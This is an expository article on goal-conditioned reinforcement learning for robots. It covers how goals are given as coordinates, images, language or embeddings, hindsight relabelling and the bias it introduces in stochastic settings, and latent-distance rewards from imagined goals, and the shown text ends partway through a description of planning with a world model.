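# Goal-conditioned policies: targets given as learned embeddings, images or language

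## How a policy takes a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy is a controller, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the current situation and a description of an outcome and computes the next action towards that outcome. Changing the description changes what the network does without changing its weights. These policies are used mainly in robotics, because one arm may have to do different tasks, such as putting away mugs and sorting screws, but they also suit navigation and games.

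Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to achieve a single goal. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy (the rule that picks actions) to make the sum of future rewards as large as possible. If an engineer rewards a robot arm for putting a mug on the top shelf, that goal is fixed in the network's weights, and the trained network has no input for specifying the bottom shelf instead. Changing the goal to the bottom shelf requires a new reward function and a new training run.

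### From a table to a network

The idea of making the goal an input is old. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, looked at agents that must reach one particular situation as soon as possible, where that situation keeps changing. Think of a delivery robot that gets a new errand whenever it finishes the last. The algorithm, DG learning, has no reward function at all. It keeps a table of $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps from situation $s$ to goal $g$ if the agent starts with action $a$ and acts optimally from then on. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the definition:

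$$DG^*(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} DG^*(s',a',g)$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the whole quantity is 0 when $s = g$. After each real step, the algorithm moves the entry for that step slightly towards one plus the smallest entry for the state the agent reached. To act, it takes the action with the smallest entry for the current state and goal.

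The transition from $s$ to $s'$ in that update does not depend on the goal the robot was pursuing, so a single step can correct the table for every goal at once. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating, and reported that with it DG learning coped with changing goals using an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning, the standard method of the time. The table takes a lot of memory, because it needs $|S|^2|A|$ entries, or 400 million for a 100 by 100 grid with four moves. It also provides no useful values for a goal whose entries have never been updated.

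In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table of values with a network. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a state. Their network, $V(s,g;\theta)$, also takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one goal can carry over to similar ones. The simplest version joins state and goal into one long input. In the two-stream version, which they favoured, one network turns the state into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector, and a simple function such as a dot product combines the two into a value.

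The two streams were trained in two stages. The first stage arranged known values in a grid, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and factorised it by finding a short vector for every row and column such that multiplying a row's vector by a column's vector gives the value where they meet. The second stage trained the two networks to output those vectors. This was about ten times faster than training everything at once. Under this scheme, a goal's vector is whatever list of numbers produces the right values, and it need not otherwise resemble the goal.

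This carried over to new goals that lay among the training goals, but only a little to goals outside the area they covered. In a small gridworld with deadly lava squares, a network trained on half of the possible goals gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth, the policy scored about 24% on a scale where random behaviour gets 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each pellet was a goal given by its screen coordinates, a network trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for five others that looked much like the ones separate learners had found. Schaul and colleagues judged this similarity by eye and had only informal evidence of how well the policies played.

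A network can also take only the state as input and output values for every goal at once, so that the user then picks the row for the desired goal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) built such a network in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. With 512 goals in a Minecraft-like game, it brings back Kaelbling's all-goals updating at a 34% slowdown over learning one goal at a time. It did well on hard goals but could do worse than the usual design on easy ones, which they attribute to the network spreading its capacity over all 512 goals when only one matters. The bigger limitation for image and language goals is that the network needs a finite list of goals. A new photograph or sentence won't be on that list, so it has to be given to the network as an input.

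### The terms, with a mug

A robot arm stands at a table and has to move a mug from the table to a shelf above it.

The *state* $s$ is everything about this scene that affects what happens next: the arm's joint angles and velocities, and the position, rotation and speed of the mug. The *observation* is the part that reaches the policy, such as a camera image. Papers often write $s$ for both. Engineers sometimes leave part of the state out of the observation on purpose. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Fetch arm to move boxes and pucks without giving the policy the velocities, because a policy with fewer inputs is easier to put on a physical robot. The *action* $a$ is the next command; for the Fetch arm it is four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper and one for its fingers.

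The *goal space* $G$ is the set of goals that one may hand to the policy. Each goal $g$ comes with a *success test* $f_g(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. Andrychowicz and colleagues also assume an *achieved-goal map* $m$, which returns, for any state, a goal that this state satisfies. When goals are positions in space, $m(s)$ is just where the mug is, and the test is a distance check:

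$$f_g(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \|m(s) - g\| \le \varepsilon$$

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which turned the Fetch tasks into a public benchmark, sets the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at 5 cm. The *reward* $r(s,g)$ is 0 when the object is within $\varepsilon$ of the goal and −1 otherwise. *ACDC* (2026) still uses this form. Farama's *Multi-goal API*, which many researchers use to run these tasks, keeps the observation, the desired goal and the achieved goal in separate fields, so anyone can recompute the reward for a different goal.

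A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) treats the pair $(s,g)$ as one enlarged state in which $g$ stays fixed during each attempt. The policy is then an ordinary policy over these enlarged states, so the standard algorithms apply to it.

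The *value* $V^\pi(s,g)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from $s$ onwards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. There is a neat link between value and time. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival, once, and 0 before. If the best policy needs 50 steps to get the mug onto the shelf and $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal value $V^*$ is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. Running this backwards recovers the 50 steps, and Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, define the *temporal distance* in exactly this way:

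$$d^*(s,g) = \log_\gamma V^*(s,g)$$

In a deterministic world, this is the length of the shortest path. In a stochastic one, it differs from Kaelbling's expected number of steps. If a route takes 1 step half of the time and 99 steps the other half, the expected count is 50, but the discounted version is about 38, because discounting penalizes a very late arrival only slightly more than a late one. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that the same value can also be read as a scaled density, which measures how likely the policy is to be at the goal at some future time.

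An *encoder* $\varphi$ is a network that turns a goal $g$ into a vector $\varphi(g)$, called the *goal embedding*. The policy then becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \varphi(g))$. *ACDC* instead uses $\varphi$ for the achieved-goal map, and Schaul and colleagues use it for the embedding of the state.

### Coordinates, a photograph, a sentence, a vector

Schaul and colleagues said they would side-step "the thorny issue of where goals come from, and how they are represented", but anyone training a policy to handle a real mug has to address it.

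The first option is to give the goal as coordinates. Someone measures the spot on the shelf, or a program computes it from a map of the kitchen, and the resulting three numbers, in metres, can go into the policy unchanged. The success test is harder, because it needs the mug's position in the same coordinate frame at every moment. A simulator already has that position, but in a real kitchen the mug has to be tracked.

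To give the goal as a photograph, a person puts the mug on the shelf, takes a picture, and puts the mug back on the table. An image encoder turns the pixels into a vector. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave a simulated robot's policy an image of a block in its target position, with the arm in a random pose. The reward came from the simulator's record of how far the block was from the target's three coordinates, not from the image. A robot that has only the picture needs another way to tell whether it has succeeded.

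A sentence such as "put the mug on the shelf" is the easiest form of goal for a person to give. A language encoder turns the words into numbers; vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, take their goals this way. The sentence doesn't include a test of whether the goal has been reached. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026), the instruction names a green or a yellow target, and a pair of logic formulas checks whether the block is within 5 cm of one or the other, so the formulas link the colour word to a location. *LaGEA* (2025) describes the Fetch task to its agent as "Pick up the box and place it at the desired 3D goal position", which doesn't give the position's coordinates, so they have to come from elsewhere.

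The achieved-goal map $m(s)$ also has no single goal to return when goals are sentences, because one state can satisfy several. A mug on the shelf satisfies "put the mug on the shelf", and also "clear the table" if nothing else was on the table. Matthews and colleagues argue that this is normal for the goals people care about, such as folding the laundry, and that methods which assume one goal per state cannot handle it natively.

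The remaining form is a bare vector, a few hundred numbers with no image or text attached. Usually a program supplies it. Schaul and colleagues suggested that a higher-level policy could steer a lower one by choosing its goals, and if the lower policy takes embeddings as input, the higher one can output them directly. A person can also encode a photograph once, store the vector and reuse it later without running the encoder again. However, the vector is close to noise for a policy that wasn't trained on that encoder's output.

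*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as an embedding vector paired with a function that measures progress towards it. On this account, the embedding gets its meaning both from the progress function, which determines what counts as reaching the goal, and from the policy, which determines how the agent acts when given that embedding. This seems right, but the progress function and the policy are separate, and nothing guarantees that a given vector means the same thing under both.

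### What someone wants and what the robot does

People can easily use "the goal" for four different things. The first is the outcome a person wants, such as having the mug out of the way, upright, and where they can reach it tomorrow. The second is the photograph they supply, which also shows the afternoon light and whatever else was on the shelf that day. The third is the embedding $\varphi(g)$ that the encoder computes from the photograph. The fourth is where the mug actually ends up after the arm moves.

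A robot given a photograph as its goal can fail because of the photograph, the encoder or its own execution. If the photograph shows the mug on the wrong shelf, a robot that matches it perfectly will put the mug on the wrong shelf. If the encoder gives a photograph of the top shelf and one of the bottom shelf the same vector, the policy must behave the same way for both, however long it is trained, because its goal input is identical. Even if the photograph and vector are right, the gripper can still drop the mug.

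The success test checks only part of this. Suppose the mug lands on its side, 4 cm from the target. The state includes the mug's rotation, but the Fetch goal is only a position, so $m(s)$ discards the rotation and the test returns 1. A benchmark success rate of 90% therefore means that the outcome matched the supplied goal, by the test's criterion, in nine attempts out of ten. It doesn't measure how often the person got what they wanted.

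Some training methods directly use one of these gaps. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) distinguishes the goal the agent was given from the outcome it achieved, and uses the mismatch between them as negative feedback.

### Learning by acting and learning from recordings

An agent that learns by interaction repeatedly receives a goal, tries to reach it, observes what happens and adjusts. An offline learner trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and never interacts with the environment during training. Recordings are appealing because robot time is expensive and a half-trained arm can damage objects.

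Both can serve many goals because, as with Kaelbling's table, the goal changes what the robot does but not the physics. Colas and colleagues use this to distinguish goals from tasks in general. Two goals differ only in their reward, whereas two tasks may also differ in how the world responds, as when the mug is heavier or the shelf is slippery. Because the physics is the same for every goal, a recording of an arm lifting a mug is evidence about lifting that mug, whatever goal the arm was pursuing.

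An agent that acts while it learns will try a route to the shelf that it overrates, fail, and correct its estimate, whereas an offline learner keeps the error until somebody deploys it. The offline learner also depends on what the recordings contain. If no one ever put a mug on the top shelf, it has to extrapolate to that goal, and the four-room maze is an example of how such extrapolation can turn out.

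Recordings may also lack goals. A log of joint angles and camera frames doesn't include the goal the arm was supposed to achieve, and training $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ requires a $g$. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the common remedy, hindsight relabelling, which takes goals from the trajectories.

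## Hindsight relabelling: training on outcomes that were reached

An untrained robot arm that has to put a mug within 5 cm of a point on a shelf will fail almost every time. If the reward is −1 at every step until the mug is in place, a failed attempt of 50 steps totals −50, whether the mug stopped 6 cm short or never left the table. The learner therefore can't tell from the rewards which failed attempts came closer. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

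Andrychowicz and colleagues reduced the problem to a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target row. Forty bits can form about a trillion rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never reach the target, and every reward it gets is −1. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, don't help, because the agent already visits plenty of different rows and there are far too many to visit them all.

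### How a failed attempt becomes a successful one

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) changes the goal after the attempt. The HER paper compares this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right.

Suppose the goal $g$ is a point on the top shelf, and the arm leaves the mug at a point $p$ on the bottom shelf. HER then works as follows:

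1. It stores every step of the attempt: the state $s$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$, the goal $g$ and the reward, which is −1 throughout.
2. It picks a new goal $g'$ that the attempt did reach. Here the achieved-goal map $m$, applied to the final state, returns $p$.
3. It recomputes the reward of each step for $g'$. The reward is still −1 while the mug is away from $p$, but 0 once the mug is there.
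4. It stores these relabelled copies next to the originals, and the learner trains on random samples from both.

The learner is usually a Q-function, $Q(s,a,g)$, which estimates the value of taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. Each update moves $Q(s,a,g')$ towards

$$r(s',g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g')$$

Most relabelled steps still have a reward of −1. From the 0 at the end, the network learns that $p$ is one step from the second-to-last state, and further updates extend this to earlier states in the trajectory. After many attempts the network has learned about many points, and because the goal is an input, it can generalise from them to the top shelf.

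Relabelling is valid, like Kaelbling's all-goals updating, because the goal doesn't change the physics. But the goal does change which actions the arm takes, so the learner has to be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this, but policy-gradient methods normally can't, because they assume the data come from the policy they are improving, and that policy might have acted differently if its goal had been $p$. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extends relabelling to these methods by reweighting the data. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, object that the weights have high variance, which makes training noisy.

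There are several ways to pick $g'$. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the attempt. For each step, the "future" strategy draws $k$ random states from later in the attempt. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried drawing from the whole attempt, and from every state the agent had visited. "Future" with $k$ at 4 or 8 worked best. With $k=4$, four out of five training samples have a hindsight goal. Performance fell when $k$ went above 8, because too few samples with the original goal remained.

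### What relabelling achieved

Without HER, a standard Q-learning network (DQN) could solve the bit-flipping task with at most 13 bits. Adding HER let it easily solve the task with up to 50. The exact limit seems to depend on the implementation, since DQN without HER learned nothing even at 8 bits in the experiments of *Hindsight policy gradients*. Those experiments also showed a large gap between learning with and without relabelling.

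The robot experiments used the simulated Fetch arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, lifting a box to a point in the air, and hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Without HER, the learning algorithm (DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions) solved none of the tasks, and adding an exploration bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, although on sliding only the "future" strategy did so. To make lifting easier to learn, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table.

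"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. Surprisingly, neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with these more informative rewards. Such a reward penalises every clumsy push in the wrong direction, and some of the agents learned not to touch the box at all. HER also helped when the target never changed, and agents learned faster when trained on many targets than on one, so relabelling is useful even when only one goal matters.

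The lifting policy was also tested on a physical robot, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had trained only on exact box positions, and after retraining with about 1 cm of random error in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Relabelling without a value function

Ghosh and colleagues do away with rewards and values altogether. Every trajectory, however bad, is a demonstration of how to get to the state where it ended. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), trains the policy to imitate these demonstrations. The policy gets a third input $h$, the number of steps left, and the training set $\mathcal{D}$ pairs each action with a state that came $h$ steps later. The loss is

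$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+h},\; h)\right]$$

Minimising this loss makes the policy more likely to take the recorded action when it is in that state with that goal. A 50-step attempt gives 1,225 such examples. The agent then acts with the improved policy, adds the new attempts to $\mathcal{D}$, and trains again.

A relabelled trajectory is a perfect demonstration only under a particular definition of success. Ghosh and colleagues maximise the probability $J$ of being at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early. If an arm waves about for 40 steps and then places the mug, it has perfectly demonstrated how to have the mug there at step 50, but its trajectory would be a terrible demonstration of the quickest route.

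They also prove that GCSL improves a lower bound on what it is supposed to improve:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C$$

$J_{\text{GCSL}}$ is the imitation objective, $T$ is the length of an attempt, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The bound is loose. $J$ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but with $T = 50$ and a difference of 1%, the middle term is already 0.98. A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but only in deterministic environments and for data that cover everything. In the reported experiments, GCSL did better than value-based and policy-gradient methods on several simulated robot tasks.

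Imitation also has no action to copy if no recorded attempt went from a given state to the goal. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *GCHR* that the later variants, which give better demonstrations more weight, still pull the policy towards its past behaviour. Their method keeps a Q-function and also nudges the policy towards the actions it would take for other goals the agent has visited along the way.

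### When one state satisfies many goals

Matthews and colleagues point out that HER assumes a binary reward for each goal and a known function that returns the one goal a state achieves. No such function exists in Craftax, the Minecraft-like game on which they tested their all-goals network, because a single frame can achieve several goals at once, such as owning a stone pickaxe, carrying five pieces of wood and standing next to a furnace. Using the whole state as the goal doesn't work either, because the game generates a new world for every episode and the agent never sees the same observation twice.

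The game does have a success test for each of its 512 goals. Instead of choosing a $g'$, Matthews and colleagues therefore test every step against every goal, and the all-goals network learns from all 512 results in a single update. Relabelling 512 copies of each step to do the same thing ran 264 times slower, and they didn't pursue it.

On the full game, HER improved the underlying learner only marginally, while the all-goals network improved it a lot. On a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better than the all-goals network. The best results came from training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the all-goals network and using the all-goals network to guide it. For example, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal on its own. The all-goals network learned it early but badly, and its occasional successes were enough for the ordinary network to learn it well.

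This removes the need for a map from states to achieved goals, but someone still has to define a success test for every goal. When the goal is a photograph, the reward usually has to come from a learned measure instead.

### The bias that chance introduces

All of the Fetch tasks are deterministic. Relabelling can go badly wrong when luck is involved, and a small example shows how.

From the start state, action A always reaches $g$ in two steps. Action B reaches $g$ in one step with probability 0.1, and otherwise leads to a state the agent can't leave. The reward is 1 on arrival and the discount is 0.9, so A has value 0.9 and B has value 0.1.

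If every goal in the training data is an outcome that was reached, a sample in which B leads to the trap gets the trap as its new goal. B's samples have the goal $g$ only when B reached $g$, so among samples with that goal B always succeeds, and its estimated value is 1. The learner therefore prefers B and ends up in the trap nine times out of ten.

The choice of reward doesn't matter here. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual conventions, and both lead to the same mistake:

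| | A, true value | A, relabelled | B, true value | B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, 0 otherwise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −1 per step until arrival | −1 | −1 | −9 | 0 |

This may seem to contradict the argument that the goal doesn't affect the physics. A goal chosen *before* the action doesn't affect it. But a goal chosen afterwards, from what happened, carries information about how the dice fell. Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, work out the size of the distortion. Leaving out the policy's own goal and the number of steps left, their formula is

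$$P(s' \mid s,a,g') = \frac{P(g' \mid s')}{P(g' \mid s,a)}\; P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $P(g' \mid \cdot)$ is the chance that relabelling will pick $g'$. For action B and goal $g$, that chance is 1 once the agent has landed on $g$, and 0.1 before the outcome is known. The ratio is 10, and it turns the true probability of 0.1 into an apparent 1.

HER is less extreme than this, because it keeps some samples with their original goal, and those include B's failures. How much these samples help depends on how often $g$ is the original goal. Take $k=4$ and an agent that tries B equally often whatever its goal is. If the goal is always $g$, B appears to succeed about 36% of the time, and the learner correctly prefers A. If $g$ is the goal in fewer than one attempt in twenty, B appears to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the learner prefers B. A robot whose target could be anywhere on a tabletop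 is much closer to the second case.

Imitation does better in this example. If the agent has tried A and B equally often and we ignore the input $h$, B accounts for only 1 in 11 of the demonstrations that reached $g$, because its failures count as demonstrations of other goals. The policy would still choose B about 9% of the time.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that the problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states, adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently makes HER overvalue that action for every goal, because wherever the agent lands, the action looks like a good way to get there. In their experiments, HER learned to choose this action every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias in deterministic environments where every target is reachable, which fits its success on the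 Fetch tasks.

### Corrections

*ARCHER* (2018) was an early attempt to reduce this bias. According to Schramm and colleagues, it weights hindsight samples differently from the rest in the loss. I don't expect one fixed weight to remove the bias, because the ratio above differs from step to step.

 

A later proposal, Bias-Corrected HER, calculates the weights analytically, but Schramm and colleagues believe that its derivation is wrong. The derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, which is false when the goal is taken from what happened next.

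Blier and Ollivier avoid relabelling instead. At each step, their algorithm, δ-DQN, raises the value of the current state and action for the goal that this state achieves, and separately passes values back from the next state for a goal drawn independently of the trajectory. Drawing the second goal independently removes the bias. δ-DQN learned in the environment with the freezing action, where HER failed, but it couldn't learn the Fetch pushing task, which HER could. Its updates have higher variance, and its network has to represent values that are huge near the goal and tiny everywhere else.

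USHER keeps the relabelling but weights each sample to cancel the ratio. The value network receives two goals, one that the policy is pursuing and one that determines the reward, and relabelling changes only the second. Another output of the network estimates how likely each goal is to come up in hindsight, and the weights are computed from this estimate. In the example, a step in which B landed on $g$ gets a weight of 0.1 divided by 1, which brings B's value back down from 1 to 0.1. The division fails when an outcome could never have led to the goal, as with the trap, so USHER mixes in goals drawn at random from the whole goal space.

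USHER does better than HER on tasks where chance affects the outcome. When a simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target with a 50% chance of wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. In a driving task with a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light, while USHER learned to wait. The two did equally well on the deterministic Fetch tasks, so the correction seems to do little harm there, though it requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

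There is much less evidence from a physical robot. On a course where an obstacle could block the short route, USHER reached six goals out of ten and HER reached four. Schramm and colleagues had computed the actions in simulation and replayed them on the robot, so the test shows little about how either policy reacts to real surprises. The version they ran also isn't strictly unbiased, because they limit the range of the weights to keep training stable. The proof that USHER is unbiased also assumes that nothing relevant is hidden from the agent. The wind in the throwing task breaks that assumption, since it stays fixed during each throw and the robot can't observe it. USHER underestimated its rewards in that task, though it still beat HER.

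Some corrections with similar names address a different problem. To learn faster, an algorithm can add up the rewards from several recorded steps before using its own value estimate, but those steps reflect an older policy's choices, which can bias the result. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies this error in deterministic environments, where hindsight bias doesn't occur. Correcting the multi-step error wouldn't stop a robot from choosing B.

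### What a relabelled goal stands for

Relabelling also determines what the policy learns to treat as its goal. In the Fetch tasks, a relabelled goal specifies only the box's position. GCSL uses the entire later state as the goal, without first mapping it to an achieved goal.

Suppose an attempt ends with the mug on its side on the bottom shelf, the gripper to its left, and a spoon on the floor that the arm knocked off the table. When GCSL uses this state as a goal, the spoon is as much a part of the goal as the mug. Nothing in the training example indicates that only the mug matters, whereas a person describing the recording in one sentence would probably leave the spoon out. If someone later supplies this state as a goal because they want the mug on that shelf, a perfectly trained policy will also knock the spoon onto the floor.

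Motion is another such detail. Wu and Chen count a trial as a success only if the object stays at the goal position, not if it slides through. The "future" strategy can pick a goal from the middle of a slide. If that goal is only a position, the object has reached it, even though it is about to leave. If the goal is the full state, it includes the object's speed, and the policy learns to make the object pass through that point at that speed.

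A map that keeps only the mug's position avoids copying the spoon, but it treats all states with the mug in the right place as equally good. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can get from any state that satisfies a goal to any other state that satisfies it, and that all of these states are about equally good starting points for other goals. This is reasonable for a wheeled robot that can arrive at the same spot facing north or south. It fails if the mug breaks on the way, because a broken mug in the right place still satisfies the goal, but the agent can't make it whole again.

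## Goal images and latent distance as the measure of success

A robot whose goal is a photograph of a mug on a shelf needs a measure of distance between that photograph and the current camera frame that shrinks as the mug approaches the shelf. The negative of this distance can serve as the reward.

### Why comparing pixels fails

The obvious measure is the sum of squared pixel differences between the current image and the goal image, but this sum doesn't fall as an object approaches its target until the object overlaps the target position. Suppose a 48 by 48 pixel image, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a dark mug that covers 6 by 6 pixels and is 0.5 darker than the background. If the mug is in the wrong place, 36 pixels differ where it is and another 36 where it should be, so the sum is 72 × 0.25 = 18, whether the mug is right beside its target or at the far end of the shelf.

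Now suppose the mug is exactly where it should be, but a cloud has darkened the whole picture by 0.1. The squared differences across all 2,304 pixels sum to 23. By this measure, a correctly placed mug in dimmer light is further from the goal than a misplaced mug in the original light. The arm causes a similar problem because it often covers more pixels than the mug. A policy can then get more reward by copying the arm's pose from the photograph than by moving the mug.

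In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) compressed each image into a short learned vector and measured success by the distance between the vectors for the current image and the goal image.

### Practising on imagined goals

Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG) gets its vectors from a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder network turns an image into a normal distribution over short vectors, called latents, and RIG uses the mean of that distribution. The decoder network turns a latent back into an image. Training makes the decoded image match the original and keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution, called the prior. As a result, a random draw from the prior usually decodes to a plausible scene.

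RIG then works as follows:

1. The robot moves at random and records images, and the VAE trains on them. Most of the simulated tasks used 10,000 images.
2. Before each practice attempt, the program draws a latent $z_g$ from the prior. This is the imagined goal, and nobody has to photograph it.
3. The policy receives the latent of the current frame together with $z_g$, and picks an action. With $e$ as the encoder and $s'$ as the next frame, the reward is

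$$r = -\,\|e(s') - z_g\|$$

4. The learner relabels past steps. Half of the new goals come from later in the same attempt, as in HER's "future" strategy, and the other half are fresh draws from the prior.
5. Once training is over, a person supplies a photograph. The encoder turns it into $z_g$, and the policy handles it like any imagined goal.

The latent distance gives a different reward for every state, so RIG can relabel a step with any goal, not just one the attempt reached. Goals sampled from the prior also don't depend on what happened during the attempt, so they don't introduce HER's hindsight bias.

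Real latents don't quite follow the VAE's prior, so Nair and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the latents of the training images and drew from that instead. They also kept training the VAE during practice, because a better policy reaches scenes that random movement never produced. For the reward, they tried weighting each latent dimension by the encoder's certainty about it, which has a probabilistic interpretation, but unweighted distance worked better.

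In simulation, RIG controlled a Sawyer arm that had to reach for a point, push one or two pucks, open a door, or pick up a ball. It beat the earlier image-based methods and came close to an "oracle" that trained on the true positions. With two pucks it beat the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local minima. HER performed poorly when its reward was pixel distance. RIG also learned more slowly with pixel distance than with latent distance, a comparison that isolates the effect of the reward.

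On a physical Sawyer arm, using only camera images as input, RIG learned to reach in about an hour. Pushing a puck took 25,000 samples, two and a half times as many as reaching. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for HER. RIG's standard deviation was 2.5 cm, so a fair number of its attempts would probably fail the Fetch benchmark's 5 cm test.

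RIG uses the same encoder for the policy's input and its reward, so a given vector represents the same thing in both. But if the encoder drops something, the policy has no information about it and the reward doesn't penalise getting it wrong. A VAE is trained to reproduce pixels, so distance in its latent space still has part of the problem with pixel distance. The encoder can easily lose a small but important object, such as a key on a table, while keeping a large, irrelevant shadow.

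### Choosing what the latent keeps

RIG also assumes that the robot can reach any goal it imagines. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) violated this assumption by giving the puck a random colour in every attempt. A VAE trained on such scenes generates images of pucks of all colours. If the imagined goal has a red puck on the left and the table has a blue one, the arm can move the blue puck to the left but can't make it red. RIG never improved on its initial random policy here.

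Their remedy, CC-RIG, splits the latent in two. One encoder turns the first image of an attempt into a context vector $z_c$, with no penalty on how much information it carries. Another turns each frame into a vector $z_t$, with the usual penalty. The decoder receives both. Because $z_c$ already provides the colour of the puck and the background, encoding them again in $z_t$ would add to the penalty without helping the decoder, so $z_t$ ends up with whatever changes during the attempt. To imagine a goal, the program draws a new $z_t$ and keeps $z_c$, so a blue puck moves but stays blue. The current state and the goal have the same $z_c$, so it cancels out of the distance.

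In simulation, CC-RIG performed almost as well as the oracle. On a physical arm, it trained on about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects, followed by a little practice. It left objects a median of 14.0 cm from the target, compared with 17.1 cm for RIG. For objects it had never seen, the median was 11.5 cm. Each median comes from only ten attempts, with a spread as large as 8 cm, so the gain over RIG is uncertain and the better result on new objects may well be luck.

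Whether something changes during an attempt is only a rough guide to whether it matters. If the arm accidentally knocks a spoon off the table, the spoon belongs in $z_t$ as much as the mug does.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, let a person decide what matters. The training data consist of pairs of images with answers to simple questions about them, such as which one shows the door open wider or the brighter lighting. From these answers, a network learns a latent in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as the door's angle. The user then lists the factors $I$ that are relevant, and the reward ignores all the others:

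$$r = -\,\|e_I(s') - z_g\|^2$$

If $I$ contains only the two coordinates of a blue block, changes in the lighting, the gripper or a red block no longer affect the reward.

The method learned these latents from only 256 or 512 simulator images. It learned faster than RIG and similar methods on tasks with distracting objects and changing light, and its lead grew as the scenes became more complex. Its latent distance also followed the true distance more closely than a VAE's, especially when there were several objects.

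Surprisingly, the better distance accounted for little of this gain. When Lee and colleagues used the new reward in SkewFit, a relative of RIG, but still sampled goals from the VAE's latent space, performance improved only slightly, and only on the harder tasks. Having the robot practise goals that differ in relevant ways seems to matter more.

The approach depends on somebody choosing the right factors. Lee and colleagues warn that spurious factors could "blind" the agent to parts of the world. And if nobody lists the mug's rotation, for example, the reward doesn't measure it, just as the Fetch success test doesn't.

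### Planning towards a goal embedding

Many recent systems keep the latent distance but don't train a policy. They learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action, and then search for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the goal's. Together, the world model and the search choose actions for a given goal, as a goal-conditioned policy would, but the world model is trained without goals.

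Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took their embeddings from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a huge collection of images. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the predictor, using recorded trajectories without rewards. To plan, the system minimises the squared distance between the predicted and the goal embedding:

$$C(a_{1:H}) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2, \qquad z_g = \text{enc}(o_g)$$

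Here $a_{1:H}$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $\hat z_H$ is the embedding that the model predicts after the last of them, and $o_g$ is the goal image. The usual search algorithm is the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw a few hundred random action sequences.
2. Predict where each one leads, and compute its cost.
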